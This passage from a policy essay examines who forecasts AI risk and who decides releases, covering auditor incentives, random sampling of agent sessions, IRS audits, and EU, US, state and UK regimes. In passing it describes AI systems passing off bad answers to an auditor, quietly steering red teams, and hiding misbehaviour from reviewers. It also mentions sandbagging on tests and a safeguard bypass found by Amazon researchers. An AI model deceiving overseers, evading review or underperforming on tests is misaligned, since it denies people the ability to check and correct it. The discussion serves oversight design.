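When an auditor finds few bad answers, further checking can seem wasteful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that gains by passing off bad answers as good ones, and an auditor that earns a reward for each bad answer it catches but loses a smaller amount for every check. If the auditor earns 10 for a catch and loses 1 for a check, it gains by checking only while more than one answer in ten is bad. Once the share of bad answers falls below that threshold, the auditor does better by checking less, which gives the system a reason to misbehave again. Harsher penalties for the system don't change the threshold, because it depends only on what the auditor earns for a catch and loses for a check.

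In a programming experiment with a small language model, Agarwal and colleagues continually adjusted the rewards of both sides, which cut false answers by up to 52%. A company can protect human review more simply by fixing the number of random reviews in advance. Otherwise, reviewers who have to justify their hours by the incidents they find would be under pressure to drop the random sample first.

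AI systems may also start deciding where human effort goes. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that AI systems could direct red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, if they explain their choices and people approve any huge shift. But an AI system could move testers away from a subject in many small steps, none of which would need approval. Assigning a fixed share of the red team's time at random would limit this.

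### Tax audits chosen at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits because something about a tax return looks suspicious, so it learns little from them about people whose returns look honest. Since the 1960s, it has also audited random samples of taxpayers. For the 2001 tax year, it examined about 46,000 randomly chosen individual returns. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the score that helps it choose other audits.

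Random audits have also helped outsiders find a fault in how the IRS selects taxpayers to audit. In 2023 a team led by Hadi Elzayn estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. The random audits showed that differences in unpaid tax could not fully explain the gap.

However, random tax audits can miss well-hidden evasion. John Guyton and colleagues found in 2021 that these audits detected little of the income that very rich people concealed in offshore accounts and complex businesses. Someone who reads an AI agent's session may similarly overlook misbehaviour the agent has hidden well.

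### Who should draw the sample

The IRS both designs the score and draws the random sample, so it is not a precedent for separating those two jobs. But taxpayers don't choose which of their returns the IRS examines. An AI company that scores its own agents' sessions, draws the sample and reports the incident rate is auditing itself.

Such a company could keep drawing samples until one was clean, just as it could rerun a safety test until its model passed. In the example with 260 hidden bad sessions, up to five draws of 50 would give it about a 78% chance of a clean sample. To prevent this, the company could give an outside reviewer a numbered list of all its sessions, and the reviewer could pick 50 numbers at random. The company could not redraw the sample or change the list after learning the numbers.

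The list also has to be complete. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations, so a random sample of filtered conversations would have included none of the contractors'. The compute records that Dean and Larsen propose would help, because every session uses chip time. An auditor could compare the chip time used by the listed sessions with the total and ask about any large difference.

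Company staff could read the sampled sessions, and an outside reviewer could recheck a fifth of them, as the spot checks in Gujarat did with auditors' readings. This would limit the reviewer's access to customers' private information, which many sessions contain. The reviewer should choose which fifth to recheck, but only after the staff have recorded their judgements.

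## Dividing the roles in AI law and government

Most of the outside checks on AI companies described so far depend on the company's consent. A law can require a forecast, specify who checks it, and let someone outside the company stop a release. Current laws mostly require the forecast but leave the release decision to the company.

| Regime | Who forecasts | Who outside the company can block a model | Who else can contest the forecast |
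|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company | The European Commission, usually after release | A scientific panel, by sending alerts |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Courts, within narrow limits |
| US voluntary framework | The National Security Agency, with other agencies | Nobody, officially | Unclear, because the rules are secret |
| California and New York | The company | Nobody | State officials, mainly if a statement is false |
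| United Kingdom | The company and a government institute | Nobody | The institute, if the company gives it access |

### Europe's panel of scientists

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. A company that signs the code sets its own limit on acceptable risk and judges whether its model stays within that limit. The company normally sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not need the office's approval.

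The AI Office can step in later. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 68 creates a panel of scientists who must be independent of AI companies. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, Article 90 lets them send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. This gives the Commission, as allocator, a second forecast, but unlike the food safety authority's opinions, an alert comes only after the panel suspects a risk. The Commission also selects the panel's members and is free not to act on an alert. It decides whether to request company information on the panel's behalf, so the panel may struggle to contradict a company's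 forecast.

The Code of Practice adds some separation by calling for each company to assign the monitoring of these risks to an executive who does not also run research or product development. It also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the company's models. A company can skip this testing if its model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a real search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The company makes the safety comparison itself, so if it forecasts low risk, it may not need an outsider to check that forecast.

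Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026, so its powers have had little time to be tested. Outsiders see little of the forecasts, because the code asks companies to publish only summaries, and to do so only if these would help assess or reduce the risks.

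### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the United States, the Commerce Department contains both a forecaster and an allocator. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, and its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. Both answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

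Three days later, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order came after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read their report, told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had tried the method only on known weaknesses and on code with deliberately planted flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's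 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including some much less capable ones.

The government published no forecast to support the order. In a leaked letter, Lutnick expressed a fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models would enable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided its evidence only verbally. So outsiders had no probability or estimate of the harm to examine, and no comparison with the models that stayed on sale.

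It isn't clear who made the forecast. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. But Lutnick had cited the export bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

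By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. However, they may have reached that opinion only after the order, and the public knows about it only from Anthropic, which benefits from it.

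### What a written forecast would have shown

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could get around Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic replied that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, and that this gap gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Both arguments depend on how much one can infer from a small gap about the chance of a much larger one.

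Suppose officials had started with a 10% chance that attackers would soon be able to defeat Fable's safeguards across the board, and that researchers find a small gap within days in 90% of models with weak safeguards and 60% of models with strong ones. The Amazon report should then raise the estimate from 10% to only about 14%. But if researchers find such gaps that quickly in only 10% of models with strong safeguards, the estimate should rise to 50%. A written forecast would have had to include some estimate of how often researchers find gaps this quickly in models with strong safeguards, and security researchers could have compared it with their experience of other models.

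The administration's defenders can reasonably argue that an official who suspects a foreign military could misuse a model cannot wait months for a full assessment. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and he denied that the order was retaliation for earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Without a published forecast, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was based on risk or on a grudge.

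Urgency explains why there was no forecast on June 12 better than it explains why there was none afterwards, because the controls lasted 18 days, long enough to write a summary without the sensitive details. Sexton (2026) complains in *Check Before Launch* that the administration did not explain why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe.

There were also few ways to contest the order. Kessler told the committee that this kind of letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The Export Control Reform Act, on which the order relied, exempts decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on June 23 instead question whether the act applies at all, since someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives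 the model itself. If that argument succeeds, the court could overturn the order without examining the forecast.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that describes a different procedure. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The Commerce Department is only consulted. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

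This arrangement gives the forecast to an intelligence agency and formally leaves the decision with the company, but companies have reason to think the government decides. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary procedure. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result a licensing system, though the two think tanks have very different politics.

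The administration finished the framework in August but shared it only with participating companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public does not know which models the framework covers, where the threshold lies, or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites an official who said the government has no obligation to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

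There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A company that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. But these reasons don't apply to the name of the official who decides, the deadline for a decision, or the way to appeal. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access but not the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out if the rules were secret.

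Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it in September, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

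### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves both roles with the company but makes more of the forecast public. A large developer must publish its method for assessing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a release.

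SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that believed the risk was 1% and published 0.4% would break this rule, though it could be hard to prove what the company believed. A company that had sincerely convinced itself that the risk was 0.4% would probably not break it, unless the state could show that its reasoning was unreasonable. The law therefore deals with lying much better than with the honest bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors.

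New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The office will be able to question a company's forecast, but the company will still decide whether to release the model.

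### A tester that cannot say no

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the company could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Sexton puts the agency's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

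For example, suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team 45 days, and the deadline is 60 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two evaluations after 45 days and two more after 90. Three of the five models can therefore go on sale before CAISI finishes evaluating them. A company that expected a bad result could also improve its chances by submitting its model when CAISI was busy.

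A tester that can't veto a release has less reason to exaggerate a danger for fear of blame, and companies have less reason to fight its findings. More releases also go ahead, so more of the tester's forecasts can be scored against what happens. But a company can also release a model that the tester correctly considers dangerous. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on liability for severe harms to discourage this, though Khan notes that it includes the principle without a worked-out legal standard. Even with such a standard, a company could not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

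Khan also has doubts about the forecast itself. CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it measures, and there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks, such as loss of control over an AI system. Each company would also write its own public report and decide what to redact. Khan suggests that companies file a complete copy with a regulator, who could check for omissions. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, so if Congress passed it before CAISI's methods were ready, developers might temporarily face neither state nor federal rules on those risks.

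If the rule at the deadline were changed so that a late evaluation kept a model off the market, the burden of delay would shift to the company, and a slow agency could block a safe model without ever having to justify it. A limited release could be a compromise. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and a company could keep a model at that stage until the evaluation was finished.

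### Making the government persuade a court

Later in June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The events of June 12 are a good argument for involving a court. A judge would have asked what evidence the government had, who had assessed it, and why weaker models that could do the same thing were still on sale. The government would have needed a defensible forecast, and Anthropic could have challenged it.

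If a judge took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would need to show a probability above 50%, which is 100 times the 0.5% limit in the earlier release example. The government could have an accurate, independent forecast of 10% and still be unable to act on it. A court could instead ask whether the forecast was soundly made and whether it exceeded a limit that Congress had set. The judge would still scrutinize the government's case, but the government would not have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

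Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, also objected to the high bar for blocking a model. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended its overall record, including its support for SB 53.

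Amodei's plan of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by requiring companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is the most unusual part of the plan, because it would apply even if the company's forecast were reassuring. The minimum level of precaution in Ottaviani's model works the same way. The wait would also give evaluators time to report before the decision, though even 90 days might not be enough, since METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date it covered. Somebody would still have to judge whether a model was "much stronger", and if that were the company, it could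 avoid the wait by understating the improvement.

According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Large companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than small ones. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though a smaller company would face all the costs at once when it reached the threshold.

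### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would come closest to giving the two roles to different organisations. The government would license private verifiers to check AI companies' safety claims. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if it was still in development.

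Supporters argue that private verifiers could keep up with the industry better than a government agency and would be harder for the White House to control. Sexton takes these advantages seriously but points out that the companies would pay their own verifiers. Companies in Gujarat also paid their own pollution auditors before the reforms there, and licensing did not keep the auditors honest. The bill could copy those reforms, starting with assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

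The duty to report also begins very late. A verifier that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% might not consider it imminent, so the secretary might never hear of it, even though 2% is four times the limit in the release example. Sexton notes that neither this bill nor the earlier draft it builds on requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. Requiring verifiers to send the secretary a probability for every model, with their reasons, would fix part of this with little extra work.

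Sexton's other option is for CAISI to make the release decision itself. CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private firm could, and everyone would know who was responsible. But it would then both forecast and allocate, under a secretary who has already restricted a model without publishing a forecast. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any such order to come with compulsory disclosure, court review, and possibly a way for Congress to overturn it. Those conditions would improve any of these proposals.

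### Britain's institute and the international panels

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but doesn't regulate them. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and companies give it access voluntarily. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the institute, the US government and private organisations helped look for gaps in the model's safeguards. The institute could tell Anthropic what it found, but Anthropic decided whether to release the model.

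Because the institute cannot block a model, companies risk less by giving it access, so it probably sees more. Companies can also stop cooperating if they dislike what it reports. The institute has no release decision to defend, but its parent department is responsible for both encouraging the AI industry and making AI safe. American reformers took a similar promotional role away from nuclear regulators in 1974.

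International panels are further from decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on AI's abilities and risks but doesn't recommend policies. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers control the text. They have more freedom than climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

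The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's forecasts may therefore carry less weight with the US government, which has the most power over the leading AI companies.

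Neither panel can demand a company's private test results, so neither is well placed to estimate the danger from a particular unreleased model. They could be more useful in estimating the general quantities that go into such an estimate, such as how often attackers defeat a given kind of safeguard. Chile's finance ministry similarly uses its expert panel's copper price as an input. A regulator that had to start from a published international figure and explain any departure from it would find it harder to choose a convenient one.
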